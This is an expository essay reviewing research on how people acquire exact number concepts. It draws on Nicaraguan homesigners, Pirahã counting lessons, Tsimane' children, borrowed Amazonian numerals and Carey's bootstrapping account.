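A *homesigner* is a deaf person who grew up without a shared language and communicates with self-made gestures. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four homesigners in Nicaragua, three men and a woman in their twenties who did not know one another. They had paid jobs and spent time with hearing friends and relatives, who all used numbers, but they had no conventional language in which to learn a counting sequence.

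The comparison groups help rule out other explanations. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never attended school showed what people could do without formal education. Two deaf adults who used American Sign Language showed that neither deafness nor communicating by hand prevents people from counting. The experimenter, who knew no sign language, explained the tasks to them with the same gestures she used for the homesigners. The signers' success is good evidence that the gestures made the tasks clear. The homesigners also did as well as hearing siblings and friends on a test of mental rotation.

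All four homesigners recognised banknotes and coins and knew which were worth more. Three of them did better than chance on every money task, including comparisons such as nine 10-unit coins against a 100-unit note. A person can learn the values of familiar notes and coins without having a general method for counting. The homesigners were much less exact when money wasn't involved. When they retold short animated stories to a friend or relative, they held up more fingers for larger groups, but often the wrong number, as when one man used nine fingers to describe ten sheep.

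In another task, the experimenter showed cards with different numbers of items and asked how many there were. The homesigners were always right for up to four items. For sets larger than three, they gave the exact number in 44% of trials with unlimited time and in 31% when they saw the card for only a second or two. The hearing adults did no better when they saw the card briefly (34%), but they improved far more than the homesigners when they had time to count.

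The homesigners might not have known that a set has an exact number, or they might have known it and lacked a good way to find it. To find out which was true, Spaepen and colleagues put between 3 and 20 objects in a box and held up fingers to show how many there were. Then, while the homesigner watched, they sometimes changed the number by taking out one object or doubling the set. At other times they kept the number the same by stirring the objects, leaving them alone, or taking one out and putting it back.

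The homesigners repeated the original gesture in 97% of trials when the number had not changed, and in none when it had. In trials where it had changed, they adjusted the gesture in the right direction 92.5% of the time. Estimation cannot explain this, because nobody can reliably tell 20 objects from 19 that way. The homesigners understood that removing a single object changes the number and that stirring does not. They had a central part of the idea of exact number without having learned a counting sequence, which is evidence against the claim that number words create the idea.

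The homesigners knew that sets have exact sizes, but they could not reliably reproduce sizes above three. Across six matching tasks, they were right in 93% of trials with up to three items but only 33% of trials with more. Unschooled hearing adults and ASL signers, who could and did count the larger sets, scored 91% and 94% on them, so lack of schooling cannot explain the homesigners' errors.

Fingers were only a partial tool for the homesigners, but they helped with matching sets. When the discs were in view, the homesigners raised a finger for each one and used the raised fingers to decide how many to put down. They matched 61% of the larger sets exactly this way, and their wrong answers were off by only one or two. They were nearly perfect up to ten items on the untimed cards, perhaps for the same reason. But when the experimenter knocked on a homesigner's fist and the homesigner had to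 return the same number of knocks, none of the four used fingers to keep track. They also didn't use the simplest method for the visible discs, placing one disc beside each of the experimenter's.

In *Generating a Lexicon Without a Language Model* (2013), Spaepen and colleagues argue that homesigners' number gestures represent the items one by one, while a number word represents the whole set. Someone who has raised nine fingers has to remember all nine or keep them raised, whereas someone who says "nine" has only one symbol to remember.

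The homesigners show that earning money and living among people who count are not enough to give a person an exact method for large sets. But they had no conventional language, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether they needed number words in particular or some other part of language. Spaepen and colleagues suggest, for example, that grammar might help people learn to combine symbols into larger numbers.

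### Signers who learned to count early, late or never

Deaf adults who use Nicaraguan Sign Language allow a closer comparison, because they share a language but differ in whether they learned its number signs. According to Columbia University's *Numbers and Numerosity*, signers before 1990 mostly raised as many fingers as the number they meant, so twenty took two rounds of ten fingers. In the early 1990s they settled on quicker, one-handed signs, such as a turn of the fist with the thumb out for six.

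How people count therefore depends on when they grew up. Those who were adolescents at the time of the research learned the one-handed signs as children. Younger adults learned the two-handed signs first and the newer, one-handed signs later. People who had come of age by the late 1970s learned neither as children, and only some of them learned to count as adults.

In *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, Flaherty and Senghas (2011) gave 30 deaf and 10 hearing participants eleven matching and counting tasks. Adults who could not recite a sequence of number signs failed to reproduce exact quantities when the items came one after another. The older two-handed signs also worked as a memorised sequence, so the signs did not have to be abstract.

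People who had learned to count as adults could also keep track of quantities, although they made more errors than those who had learned as children. Their success is evidence against a fixed limit that prevents anyone who reaches adulthood without numerals from learning exact number. However, these learners had lived all their lives among people who counted, so the result may not apply to adults who encounter numbers for the first time. Their extra errors could come from starting late or from having less practice.

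The adults who never learned to count belonged to the oldest generation of signers, and many people of that age probably had less contact with any sign language when they were young. The comparison therefore does not completely isolate the effect of number signs. Some of the non-counters could also find the exact size of a large set in certain situations. Columbia University takes this to mean that there may be ways to understand number other than memorising a counting sequence. Like the homesigners' use of fingers, the non-counters' other methods did not work for every kind of task, and they failed when the items disappeared one by one.

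### Late access to language and sets of two or three

Deaf children of hearing parents often have little access to any language in their first years. In *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (2025) asked whether this delay in learning language affects even the ability to track small sets, which infants and many animals have without language. They expected no effect.

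They tested 153 children in the United States, aged three to seven, in four groups:

| First language | Children | Mean age at first exposure | Mean socioeconomic score (3 to 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English from birth, hearing | 57 | Birth | 54 |
| ASL from birth, deaf or hard of hearing | 27 | Birth | 49 |
| English later, deaf or hard of hearing | 41 | 2 years | 50 |
| ASL later, deaf or hard of hearing | 28 | 3 years 6 months | 37 |

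Each child watched an experimenter drop balls into the head of a wooden elephant. Some or all of the balls rolled out of its trunk, and the child had to decide whether to praise the elephant or help it sneeze out a stuck ball. Quam and colleagues analysed two trials, one in which two balls went in and two came out, and one in which three went in and two came out. To pass, a child had to get both right, which someone guessing would do a quarter of the time.

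The odds of passing, meaning the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, were 2.58 times as high for children who had a language from birth as for those who got one later. Whether the language was spoken or signed made no difference. Children from families with higher socioeconomic scores also did better. The late learners' families had lower scores on average, but the effect of late exposure remained after the researchers allowed for this.

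A further analysis took into account whether children understood the cardinal principle, that the last number in a count gives the size of the whole set. The researchers tested this by asking them to put a certain number of toy fish in a bowl. The odds of passing the elephant task were 5.8 times as high for children who understood the principle, and early exposure to language still had a separate effect. The direction of influence is unclear, because keeping track of small sets may help children learn to count, and learning to count may help them attend to small sets.

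Two trials per child are weak evidence that late language weakens small-set tracking itself. The task also required children to follow the instructions, keep watching, and connect a missing ball with a sneeze. In earlier research, hearing children who did not yet understand the cardinal principle performed almost perfectly on such small sets, so the task does not seem to require that principle. The result may reflect a wider effect of language deprivation on attention or memory.

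This possibility complicates the comparison with homesigners, who had even less access to language. But a general effect probably does not explain most of their difficulty with exact numbers. In the same matching tasks, they scored 93% on small sets and 33% on larger ones, while adults who could count did well on both.

### Blocking counting in people who have it

In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) blocked counting in 20 English speakers from the Boston area. The participants wore headphones and repeated radio news aloud, word by word, while doing the same five tasks with spools and balloons that Pirahã adults had done. In pilot tests without the radio, English speakers made no errors because they counted.

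Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012), in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, reported results for 35 people, who each matched one set of every size from 4 to 12 in each task:

| Task while repeating speech | Exactly right | Mean coefficient of variation | Change as sets grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row in view, one-to-one | 91% | 0.03 | Rose |
| Row in view, uneven spacing | 97% | 0.02 | No clear change |
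| Row in view, turned at right angles | 86% | 0.04 | Rose |
| Row hidden | 84% | 0.08 | Rose |
| Spools dropped one by one into a cup | 54% | 0.14 | Flat |

People could still pair objects when they could not easily count, so they do not need to use number words while making an exact match. They may still have needed those words as children to learn the idea of an exact match.

The English speakers had much less trouble with the turned and hidden rows than the Pirahã participants had. Afterwards, some said they had mentally divided the hidden row into small groups or tried to match the turned row one object at a time. Some had occasionally managed to count despite the radio. The rising coefficient fits a mixture of such methods, which tend to fail as sets grow. English speakers may have more practice with these methods, and those in this experiment included students at a selective university.

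Only the cup task took away both the words and the visible row. The English speakers' coefficient stayed flat in this task, as the Pirahã participants' had, and Frank and colleagues concluded that both groups relied entirely on estimation. This is probably too strong for the English speakers. Estimation with a coefficient of 0.14 would give the right answer in about 38% of trials with these set sizes, but they were right in 54%, so some of them must have kept an exact count in some trials. Even so, repeating speech made them fail nearly half the trials of an otherwise easy task.

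A second experiment tested whether people needed the words to take in the number of spools or to reproduce it. Fifteen participants did the cup task under three conditions. They answered correctly 66% of the time when they repeated speech only while the spools were going into the cup, 87% when they did so only while laying out the balloons, and 53% when they did so throughout. Both stages took about the same time and involved placing objects one by one, so the difference is unlikely to come from the amount of distraction. Repeating speech interfered most while people were trying to store the number. Once they had counted the spools and remembered a word such as "nine", they could usually make a matching row even while talking.

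The third experiment added the non-verbal second task that the 2008 paper had lacked, and compared verbal with spatial interference in 24 Stanford students. The students remembered a string of consonants in one condition and the positions of squares in a grid in the other. The researchers first adjusted the difficulty for each student until both memory tasks equally disrupted a visual search for a letter L among Ts. The students then watched dots flash one after another on a screen and pressed a key repeatedly to match their number.

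They were right in 86% of trials while remembering positions and in 72% while remembering consonants. As the sets grew, the coefficient of variation fell in the spatial condition, which suggests counting, and stayed flat in the verbal condition, which suggests estimation. The second difference is useful because a general loss of concentration could lower accuracy without changing the pattern of errors.

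These experiments fit the view that number words add to the abilities all people share without replacing them. People who could not use number words gave approximate answers, with errors that grew in proportion to the size of the set. If learning to count had replaced the approximate number system, they should have been unable to answer or failed in some new way. The interference experiments also show, more directly than any comparison between groups, that the words themselves help people be exact. The same person, with the same schooling and understanding of number, becomes less exact within minutes of losing the use of number words.

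### Exact number on an imagined abacus

Verbal interference affects people who rely on words, so it can also show whether someone is using a different tool. An abacus represents a number by the positions of beads in columns, with one column for each digit. With enough training, people can calculate on an imagined abacus, a technique known as mental abacus. Frank treats it as a representation of exact number that relies on visual imagery, whereas a counting sequence relies on language. In experiments with children in India, he and the psychologist David Barner found that repeating speech disrupted calculation less in practised mental abacus users than in people who had not learned the technique.

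Frank distinguishes between a representation, which is a set of symbols for exact quantities, and a routine, which is a procedure for using those symbols in a particular task. A person needs both while doing the task. This helps explain why fingers, also a non-verbal tool, helped the homesigners more with some tasks than others. They could raise one finger for each disc they saw, but they had no routine for keeping track of knocks. Mental abacus users have learned fixed steps for entering and changing a number, so they can use their imagined beads with any numbers that fit on the columns.

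Mental abacus users had also learned ordinary number words, usually long before they mastered the imagined beads. Their skill therefore shows that people can hold and manipulate exact numbers without relying on words at the time. It does not show whether anyone could learn to do so without first learning to count.

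## What happened when counting was taught, borrowed or invented

Teaching people to count is the most direct test of the missing-tool explanation, but the evidence from it is the least controlled. The best-known attempt was evening classes in a Pirahã village. Nearly everything known about them comes from one of the teachers, who reported no comparison group or formal tests.

### The evening classes of 1980

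In 1980 the villagers asked Daniel Everett and his wife Keren (later Keren Madora) for lessons in counting and reading. They said they did not understand trade beyond barter and wanted to know whether the river traders were cheating them. Bower's *The Pirahã Challenge* reports that about 30 people attended regularly.

Everett writes that his wife, Keren, tried every evening for eight months to teach men and women to count to ten in Portuguese. The couple's three children, aged nine, six and three, sat and worked with the adults. The adults eagerly started the meetings themselves. The classes stopped when the adults concluded that they could not learn the material. None of them had learned to count to ten or could reliably add one and one, and their occasional right answers seemed to the Everetts to be chance.

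A limit on large exact numbers cannot explain the failure to add one and one, because Pirahã adults match two objects easily and so can keep exact track of the quantities in this sum. They may not have connected the Portuguese words with quantities at all, or they may have seen no point in a question with a single right answer. Everett describes people changing the subject or becoming irritated when a teacher suggested that one answer was better than another. They also made marks on paper and said Portuguese number words at random while holding up the page, and they considered their marks the same sort of thing as Everett's.

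Everett treats the reading lessons as separate from the counting lessons. By his account, the learners gave up counting because they thought they could not learn it, but they gave up reading because they rejected it. After many classes, the group read a word aloud together and laughed because it sounded like their word for "sky". When Everett told them it was their word, they answered that they did not write their language and wanted him to stop. They said they had been coming because it was fun to be together and he made popcorn.

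### A second account from the same teacher

Everett described the counting lessons again in a 2006 interview with Lessmoellmann, with some details changed. He now said they had lasted two months (Bower writes of "the next few months"). The adults had asked for the lessons so that they could understand the money traders kept offering. They had not learned a single number, though perhaps they could repeat the words. Everett also described a task, left out of his 2005 account of the classes, in which he and his colleagues asked Pirahã people to string beads. The adults could not count the beads from one to nine, but the children had learned the numbers.

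These accounts do not flatly contradict each other about the children, because the article describes lessons for men and women. But Everett did not tell Lessmoellmann how many children had learned, who taught them, or whether they could use the words to find the size of a set. The difference between two months and eight is harder to reconcile. Both accounts appeared about 25 years after the classes, and the article is more detailed.

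Everett's explanation also shifted. The learners of 1980 had said they could not learn, but in the interview he insisted that the Pirahã "do not want to count". He said he had seen other villagers shun a boy of about 11 who had learned to count. He also recalled a girl who returned from a long stay in a city hospital speaking good Portuguese but soon stopped using it. In the University of Manchester's *Whistling tribe rewrites rules of language* (2012), he said the Pirahã have no numbers "because they don't need them".

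A people may lack numerals because they have had no need for them or because they reject them as foreign. People who have had no need should take numerals up once trade makes them useful, while those who reject them should resist even when they can see the benefit. The villagers of 1980 said they could see the benefit and asked for lessons, which is evidence against a settled refusal, at least in that village at that time.

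### The dispute over Everett's description of the culture

In 2005, Everett attributed the absence of numerals to a cultural rule that people talk only about what they, or someone still alive, have experienced. Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues (2007) challenged this in *Pirahã Exceptionality* with stories collected by the anthropologist Marco Antonio Gonçalves, who spent 18 months with the Pirahã between 1986 and 1993. One story describes events that no storyteller could have witnessed. A man climbs a tree and shoots an arrow into the moon, which bleeds to death, and the world goes dark. A being named Igagai later makes another moon and sends down new animals.

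Everett does not deny that people tell such stories, but he considers them fragments of Tupi and Christian tales that the Pirahã repeat without using them to explain the world. He also doubts that Gonçalves's main informants spoke enough Portuguese to convey what Pirahã words mean. According to Nevins and colleagues, Gonçalves accepts that neighbouring peoples influenced the stories but takes this as a sign that the Pirahã belong to a wider Amazonian culture. Wherever the stories come from, people who tell them are talking about events that nobody alive has seen.

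Even if the rule exists, it explains the lack of numerals poorly, because seeing seven fish in a canoe is as immediate an experience as any. The linguist Paul Kay made a similar objection in a comment printed with Everett's article, arguing that people who prefer to talk about direct experience ought to have colour words. Everett answered that a colour sensation is immediate but a general name for it is an abstraction. But the Pirahã word for fish is also an abstraction by that standard.

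The critics also question whether the Pirahã are monolingual, which matters for judging how unfamiliar the Portuguese numerals were to them. Gonçalves wrote that most of the men understand Portuguese, though not all can express themselves in it, and that the women understand little. The Instituto Socioambiental, a Brazilian organisation, makes the same statement in its encyclopedia of indigenous peoples, but the wording is so close that it is hardly independent evidence. Stephen Levinson, another commentator, pointed out that Everett himself describes Pirahã men telling him things in Portuguese. In reply, Everett quoted the phonetician Peter Ladefoged, who visited in 1995 and called the Pirahã the only completely monolingual community he had known.

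These observers may disagree less than they seem to. Everett describes men trading with the riverboat owners using a few fixed Portuguese phrases. Someone who saw only these exchanges could reasonably say that the men understood Portuguese, even though a person can trade this way without knowing any Portuguese numerals.

Levinson complained more broadly that readers must accept many of Everett's claims on trust. Everett had conceded in a footnote that other linguists could not replicate what he wrote about Pirahã meanings unless they learned the language. His account of the classes is even harder to check, because nobody can hold them again. Still, the dispute is mostly about why the Pirahã lack numerals. Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues had done no fieldwork with the Pirahã and gave the numerals no special attention, so their criticism weakens Everett's explanation but not his report that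 the classes failed.

### Why the adults did not learn

An inborn inability peculiar to the Pirahã is the least likely reason. Everett rejected this explanation. Pirahã women have long had children with Brazilian fathers, and these children grow up in the villages, so the Pirahã are not genetically isolated. He also found that they eat well. If some Pirahã children did learn the numbers, that alone rules out an inborn limit.

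The ability to learn to count might still be limited by age. Such a limit would predict that children learn and adults don't, and a boy of 11 might still have been young enough. The best counterexample is the deaf Nicaraguans who learned to count as adults, though they made more errors than those who had learned as children. Adults may therefore be slow to learn numerals rather than unable to, and an eight-month course could not have shown which.

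Eight months is a short time for learning to count. Children in the United States usually need one to two years to get from understanding "one" to counting out any set they are asked for, even though they hear number words almost every day. In *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition in an indigenous Amazonian group*, Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022) tested Tsimane' children in Bolivia with different amounts of schooling. After half a year of school, the typical child could recite the numbers only as far as six, and the experimenter had supplied the first three. Children with a year of school or less could usually hand over the right number of objects only when asked for three or fewer. Evening classes for adults are not the same as a village school, but by this standard the Pirahã learners were not unusually slow.

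The Portuguese numerals were probably a minor obstacle. According to Bower, the Everetts spoke Pirahã well by 1980, so they could have explained the lessons in Pirahã. Tsimane' children manage with foreign numerals. Only 4% of those whom Boni and colleagues tested spoke Spanish well, but 59% counted better in Spanish than in Tsimane', probably because their schools taught the numbers in Spanish. Madora later tried number words that she had built from Pirahã, but nobody seems to have learned to count with those either.

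The style of teaching may have mattered more. Boni and colleagues note that people in small-scale societies mostly teach by letting learners watch and help, and seldom instruct them directly. A course of sums with right and wrong answers was therefore unfamiliar to the learners in its format as well as its vocabulary. The teachers might have done better to start with pairing objects, which nearly all the Pirahã adults whom Frank and colleagues later tested could do without error. They might then have introduced each numeral as a way of remembering a set that the learner had already matched.

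The learners themselves convened the classes for eight months, which is inconsistent with simple unwillingness to learn. But they may have enjoyed the classes without caring much about the subject, as the popcorn suggests. They may also have lost interest because counting to ten would have done little for them. Everett writes that the riverboat owner decided when a man had received enough goods for his nuts, and always told him that he had overspent and was now in debt. To challenge that, the man would have needed to know the prices and keep a running account. Learning ten Portuguese number words would have been only the first step towards this, and the traders would have had no reason to accept his figures.

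Short, unsuitable lessons with a distant reward are enough to explain why the adults failed. The classes provide almost no evidence for an age limit on learning to count, though they do not rule one out, since the adults failed with quantities they could certainly keep track of.

### Tsimane' children and the effect of school

The Tsimane' language has numerals, but Tsimane' children learn to count late, at an average age of about eight, compared with three or four in industrialized countries, according to MIT. Boni and colleagues wanted to know whether the children were just too shy to answer, did not know the number words, or had too little practice before starting school.

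In 2018 Boni and colleagues tested 100 children aged 4 to 11 in villages near the town of San Borja. They first asked the children to name things such as friends, vegetables or parts of the body. Eleven named nothing beyond the experimenter's examples, and the researchers left them out of the later analysis in case they were shy. Most of the children who recited no number words had named other things, so shyness was seldom the reason.

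The remaining 89 children recited the numbers in Spanish and in Tsimane'. The experimenter also asked them to move between one and eight wooden tokens from one sheet of paper to another. The table shows the average number that each age group reached before the first mistake, calculated from the published regressions. Reciting scores start at about three, because the experimenter began each count with "one, two, three", and stop at 20.

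| Age | Children | Recited up to | Moved on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 8 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 24 | 7.9 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 25 | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| 8 to 11 | 25 | 13.6 | 4.6 |

Children first did reliably better than the four-year-olds on both tasks at age seven. Tsimane' children usually start school at six or seven, and Boni and colleagues conclude that school starts children counting, but their data are less conclusive. When they analysed age and schooling together, each year of school was associated with 1.2 more words recited and 0.3 more tokens, while each year of age was associated with 1.8 more words and 0.8 more tokens. Only 17 of the children had never been to school, and they were on average just over five years old, so there were too few older ones to show how children of eight or nine count without schooling. Parents who know little arithmetic may also be less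 likely to send their children to school.

Boni and colleagues also mention a larger dataset, not yet published, in which every child who had fully learned to count had spent some time in school. This is better evidence, though a family's interest in numbers could still influence both whether a child goes to school and whether they learn to count.

Learners can know number words before they can use them. Children who could hand over exactly four tokens could usually recite about 15 numbers. Thirty-six children reached a higher number when the experimenter asked for one token, then two, then three, 17 did better when the requests came in random order, and 36 did equally well both ways. All the children who succeeded up to eight in order but not at random had been to school. They may have learned a routine that worked in the classroom order and could not yet apply it elsewhere. The Pirahã adults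 who could perhaps repeat the Portuguese numerals but never used them may have been at an even earlier stage.

Children can evidently learn to count from people who count in ordinary life. The hearing Nicaraguans who were compared with the homesigners had never been to school, yet they counted large sets accurately. Boni and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from the Tsimane' that home life without school is unlikely to teach large exact numbers, which might explain why peoples such as the Pirahã have no words for them. Young Tsimane' children do get little help at home. In a study that Boni and colleagues cite, parents spoke to their children for less than a minute per daylight hour, about a sixth as much as working-class parents in Boston. School may be the only place where many Tsimane' children encounter counting often enough.

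The research on the Mundurukú that da Silva Sinha and colleagues cite suggests that school can also improve scores without teaching anyone to count. If schooling lowered the coefficient of variation of a person's estimates from 0.15 to 0.10, their chance of reproducing a hidden row of seven exactly by estimation alone would rise from 37% to 52%. A researcher who compares schooled with unschooled adults therefore needs to look at how errors grow with set size, as well as the number of right answers.

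Learning to count may also affect how children share. In another experiment with Tsimane' children, which the MIT page describes, each child divided cookies between two others, one of whom had worked harder. Children who could count tended to give more to the harder worker, while those who could not showed no overall preference between doing this and sharing equally. Because Tsimane' children learn to count at widely different ages, the researchers could separate counting from age and schooling. Counting may make proportional shares easier to work out, or it may change what children think is fair.

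### Borrowed numerals and improvised ones

Speakers of Shipibo-Konibo, a language of western Amazonia, probably borrowed numerals from Quechua in the first half of the eighteenth century, according to Zariquiey and colleagues. Their word for five, for instance, comes from Quechua *pichqa*. Their own words for one and two became numerals by taking the first two places in the counting sequence.

The borrowed system works in tens, hundreds and thousands, and people of all ages use it. The word for a million, *millón*, comes from Spanish. Schools have helped to spread the numerals, and children now use them widely. Other Pano speakers have in turn borrowed numerals from Shipibo-Konibo. Amahuaca, a Headwaters language, got its word for three this way.

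Most speakers of the Headwaters languages did not borrow a complete set in this way. In 2023, Zariquiey and colleagues worked for two weeks with 15 speakers of seven of these languages, aged 18 to 60, and asked them to name different quantities of pebbles and sticks. In most of the languages, people called three "pair and single", four "pair and pair", and five "hand". Above five, they improvised expressions. In Hunikuin, six was "one hand and a head" and seven "one hand and the back of a head".

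The eight expressions for seven that Zariquiey and colleagues recorded are versions of one phrase. All eight combine "hand" with "pair", and they differ only in whether the speaker adds "single", "and" or a suffix meaning "quantity". These three optional parts give eight possible combinations. English speakers likewise say both "a hundred and seven" and "one hundred seven". Zariquiey and colleagues therefore overstate the variety when they take the eight expressions as a radical case of missing convention.

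The expressions for eight are better evidence. Mastanawa speakers could say "pair and pair and pair and pair" or use a phrase built on "hand". As printed, the second phrase contains two hands and a pair, which should make twelve, so either the speaker or the printer made a mistake. When three Hunikuin speakers said "three", one held up four fingers, another held up two, and only one held up three.

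Zariquiey and colleagues found that speakers of Sharanawa, another Headwaters language, hardly used their own quantity words, although a published dictionary lists numbers up to twenty and claims that most speakers use them. The researchers asked people to describe how they made food, medicines and other things, expecting phrases such as "three leaves". The speakers switched to Spanish for expressions such as "almost two hours". In earlier conversations, speakers had told the researchers that their languages have no terms above two or three and that they use the Spanish ones.

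Speakers thus improvised these phrases largely to answer a linguist's questions. They have little reason to agree on a word for seven when everyone can say *siete*. The instability of the phrases is not evidence that speakers have difficulty with exact number, and Zariquiey and colleagues did not test how accurately they could count in Spanish. The study also included only two or three speakers of each language, so it may have missed fixed expressions used in some families or villages.

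Elsewhere, people have made number words from familiar things. Zariquiey and colleagues cite Epps's work on the Nadahup languages of the northwest Amazon, where a word for two comes from "eye-quantity" and a word for three from a rubber-tree seed that grows in threes. Such words start as comparisons and become numerals only if people go on to use them in a fixed order.

Several commentators on Everett's 2005 article thought borrowing was the normal outcome. Andrew Pawley wrote that Warlpiri speakers easily learn European counting systems, and Anna Wierzbicka wrote that speakers of Australian languages readily borrow or develop numerals when they need them. Everett made the same point to Lessmoellmann, and argued that these peoples could not have borrowed number words if they were unable in principle to count. None of them gave figures or said how old the learners were. The borrowings are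 good evidence against a fixed limit on what whole peoples can learn, but they do not show what an adult can learn alone.

### Why some counting systems last

People keep a counting system when it lets them do something they cannot easily do otherwise. The Headwaters speakers use Spanish numerals for hours and days. Boni and colleagues cite studies of child street vendors in Brazil and working children in India as evidence that practice and setting influence numerical ability. The Pirahã learners of 1980 wanted numerals for trading, but the first few they learned could not have got them a better deal.

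A numeral is also of little use to a person whose neighbours don't know it. She can count by herself, but she can't ask for seven arrows or settle a debt unless the other person understands "seven" in the same way. A borrowed system has an advantage because its words and their order are already fixed, and outsiders already use it. The Shipibo-Konibo borrowed such a system from Quechua. Speakers who build their own words for six, seven and eight first have to agree on them, and Spanish numerals are usually available before they have agreed.

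The case for young learners is less certain. The Nicaraguan signers who learned as children made fewer errors than those who learned as adults, and schoolchildren helped to establish the Shipibo-Konibo numerals. But schools came long after the eighteenth century, and the first people to use the Quechua words may well have been adults who traded with Quechua speakers, though we can't tell their ages from the words. Children may matter more for keeping a system going, since they can learn it from one another and use it for the rest of their lives.

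Researchers may now be able to compare how Pirahã children and adults learn to count. In ICT's *The Amazon's Pirahã People's Secret to Happiness*, the interviewer remarks that the Pirahã are learning Portuguese and that Brazil's National Indian Foundation has built houses in one of their villages, but does not say whether anyone has learned to count. If a group of children learned the numerals together, researchers could return some years later to see who still used them. They could also offer adults the same lessons for as long as the children had needed. The two groups would differ in age but have the same teachers, number words and neighbours to count with.

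## How children learn exact number, and whether the concept is new to them

A child who learns to count may gain a new concept, or she may learn words for a concept she already had. If everyone already has the concept of seven, a teacher only has to teach the numeral for it. If people acquire the concept by learning to count, the teacher has to help them build it, and they need the right parts to build it from.

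### The Give-N task

Most of the evidence comes from a test called Give-N, which the psychologist Karen Wynn used in the early 1990s. An experimenter asks a child for a certain number of objects. Silver, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood*, had children feed plastic fish to a bear puppet. The experimenter asked for one fish, then for two. The request went up by one after a right answer and down by one after a wrong answer, until the child had succeeded twice with one number and failed twice with the next. A child who can give two fish but not three is called a "two-knower".

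A two-knower can usually recite the number words well past "two", but when someone asks her for three or five objects, she grabs a handful. She learns "three" some months later, and sometimes "four" after that. Then, at about three and a half in the United States, she begins to give the right number for every word in her counting list. Researchers call children at this stage full counters. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman point out in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (2012) that a child who only associated each word with the sets she had heard it used for would learn "five", "six" and "seven" one at a time, so the sudden change suggests that children discover a rule.

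The change is less abrupt than Give-N results suggest. Silver and colleagues also showed pairs of pictures to 143 children, most of them three years old, and asked questions such as which picture had four ducks. The children were right 88% of the time when at least one of the two numbers was within their Give-N level. When the smaller number was one or two above that level, they were right 57% of the time, slightly better than guessing. When it was further above, they were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Children therefore have a vague idea of the next number word or two before they can hand over the right number of objects, but they showed no understanding of numbers further above their level.

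Children did better when both numbers were small and when they were far apart. Silver and colleagues conclude that children use both small-set tracking and the approximate number system to interpret number words.

### The same stages at a later age

The stages might reflect the immaturity of three-year-olds rather than anything about number. In *Children's learning of number words in an indigenous farming-foraging group*, Piantadosi, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2014) were able to test this with Tsimane' children, who learn to count later. If immaturity delays the discovery of the rule, older learners might find it after learning only one or two number words. If older children can track larger sets, they might learn "five" and "six" separately before finding the rule.

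The researchers gave 92 children aged 3 to 12 a version of Give-N with one to eight coins. Most of the children fitted the stages seen elsewhere:

| Highest word understood | Children | Ages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 3 to 6 |
| "One" | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| "Two" | 19 | 4 to 8 |
| "Three" | 7 | 4 to 8 |
| "Four" | 3 | 6 to 8 |
| All (full counters) | 22 | 5 to 12 |
| Did not fit a standard stage | 22 | 4 to 11 |

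The children reached these stages roughly two to six years later than children in the United States, Russia and Japan. They rarely understood a number word without understanding the one before it.

The classification rule placed 76% of the children in a standard stage, compared with 32% when Piantadosi and colleagues shuffled the answers among the children. Much of that gap comes from the difference between children who got nearly everything right and those who did not. Among children who were not yet full counters, the rule placed 69%, compared with 54% after shuffling. The evidence for separate early stages is therefore good but less striking than in the first comparison. The test was also rough, because the experimenter asked for each number only once, usually in front of relatives and neighbours who sometimes helped.

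Even so, the older children still learned the first three number words slowly. The stages seem to come from the task of learning number words, whatever the learner's age. Adults learning numerals may also need months for the first three words, which is another reason not to conclude much from the failure of the Pirahã evening classes.

### Carey's account of how children find the rule

The psychologist Susan Carey has proposed the best-known explanation of the leap to full counting. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. It has four steps:

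1. The child memorizes "one, two, three, four, five" as sounds in a fixed order. *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* compares this to learning "eeny, meeny, miny, moe".
2. She links each of the first few words to a mental model of a set with one, two or three items. To check whether "two" fits the shoes in front of her, she pairs them with the items in the model.
3. She notices that the words and the models run in parallel. One step forward in the list goes with one more item in the set.
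4. She generalizes. If a word stands for sets of *n* items, the next word stands for sets of *n* + 1.

The last step gives "five" and "six" exact meanings, although the child has no mental model of five or six separate items. Carey holds that the resulting system can express more than any of the systems it came from. The mental models hold at most three or four items, the approximate number system cannot reliably distinguish seven from eight, and the list of number words has no meaning by itself. The process requires external symbols such as words, so babies cannot go through it.

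On Carey's account, a person without numerals or some similar set of symbols does not yet have the concept of exactly seven. She may still understand that one extra item means two groups no longer match, as the Nicaraguan homesigners and most of the Pirahã adults in Xagiopai did. The account therefore fits the results with adults, although those results do not show how anyone learns to count.

It also explains why the leap comes after "three" or "four", where small-set tracking reaches its limit, and why it came at the same point for Tsimane' children who were years older. A few results fit less well. For example, fifteen of the children Silver and colleagues tested in Pittsburgh could give five fish but not six. They may have been full counters who made a mistake, which the test couldn't rule out because it went no higher than six.

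### Fodor's argument that learning cannot produce new concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, replies to a version of the argument by the philosopher Georges Rey. It has three premises:

1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming them.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis about a new concept only by combining concepts that she already has.
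3. The concepts that simple words express cannot be broken down into other concepts.

To learn the word "seven", a child has to consider the hypothesis that it means seven. She can do this only if she can already think of exactly seven, so she already has the concept and is learning only the word. The same argument applies to "dog" and "quark", so Fodor concluded that nearly all such concepts are innate. If he was right, the innate stock of concepts sets a fixed limit on what a mind can understand, because learning can only rearrange that stock.

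Carey rejects the first two premises. People memorize phone numbers without choosing among hypotheses, and an animal that falls ill after eating a new food avoids that food without weighing alternatives. These examples refute the claim that *all* learning is hypothesis testing, but a memorized phone number is not a new concept. The fourth step of bootstrapping is a harder case for Carey because it looks very much like forming a hypothesis. A child who takes that step must already be able to think of the next word and of one more item. Fodor's challenge then becomes whether those simpler ideas are enough to produce the concept of seven.

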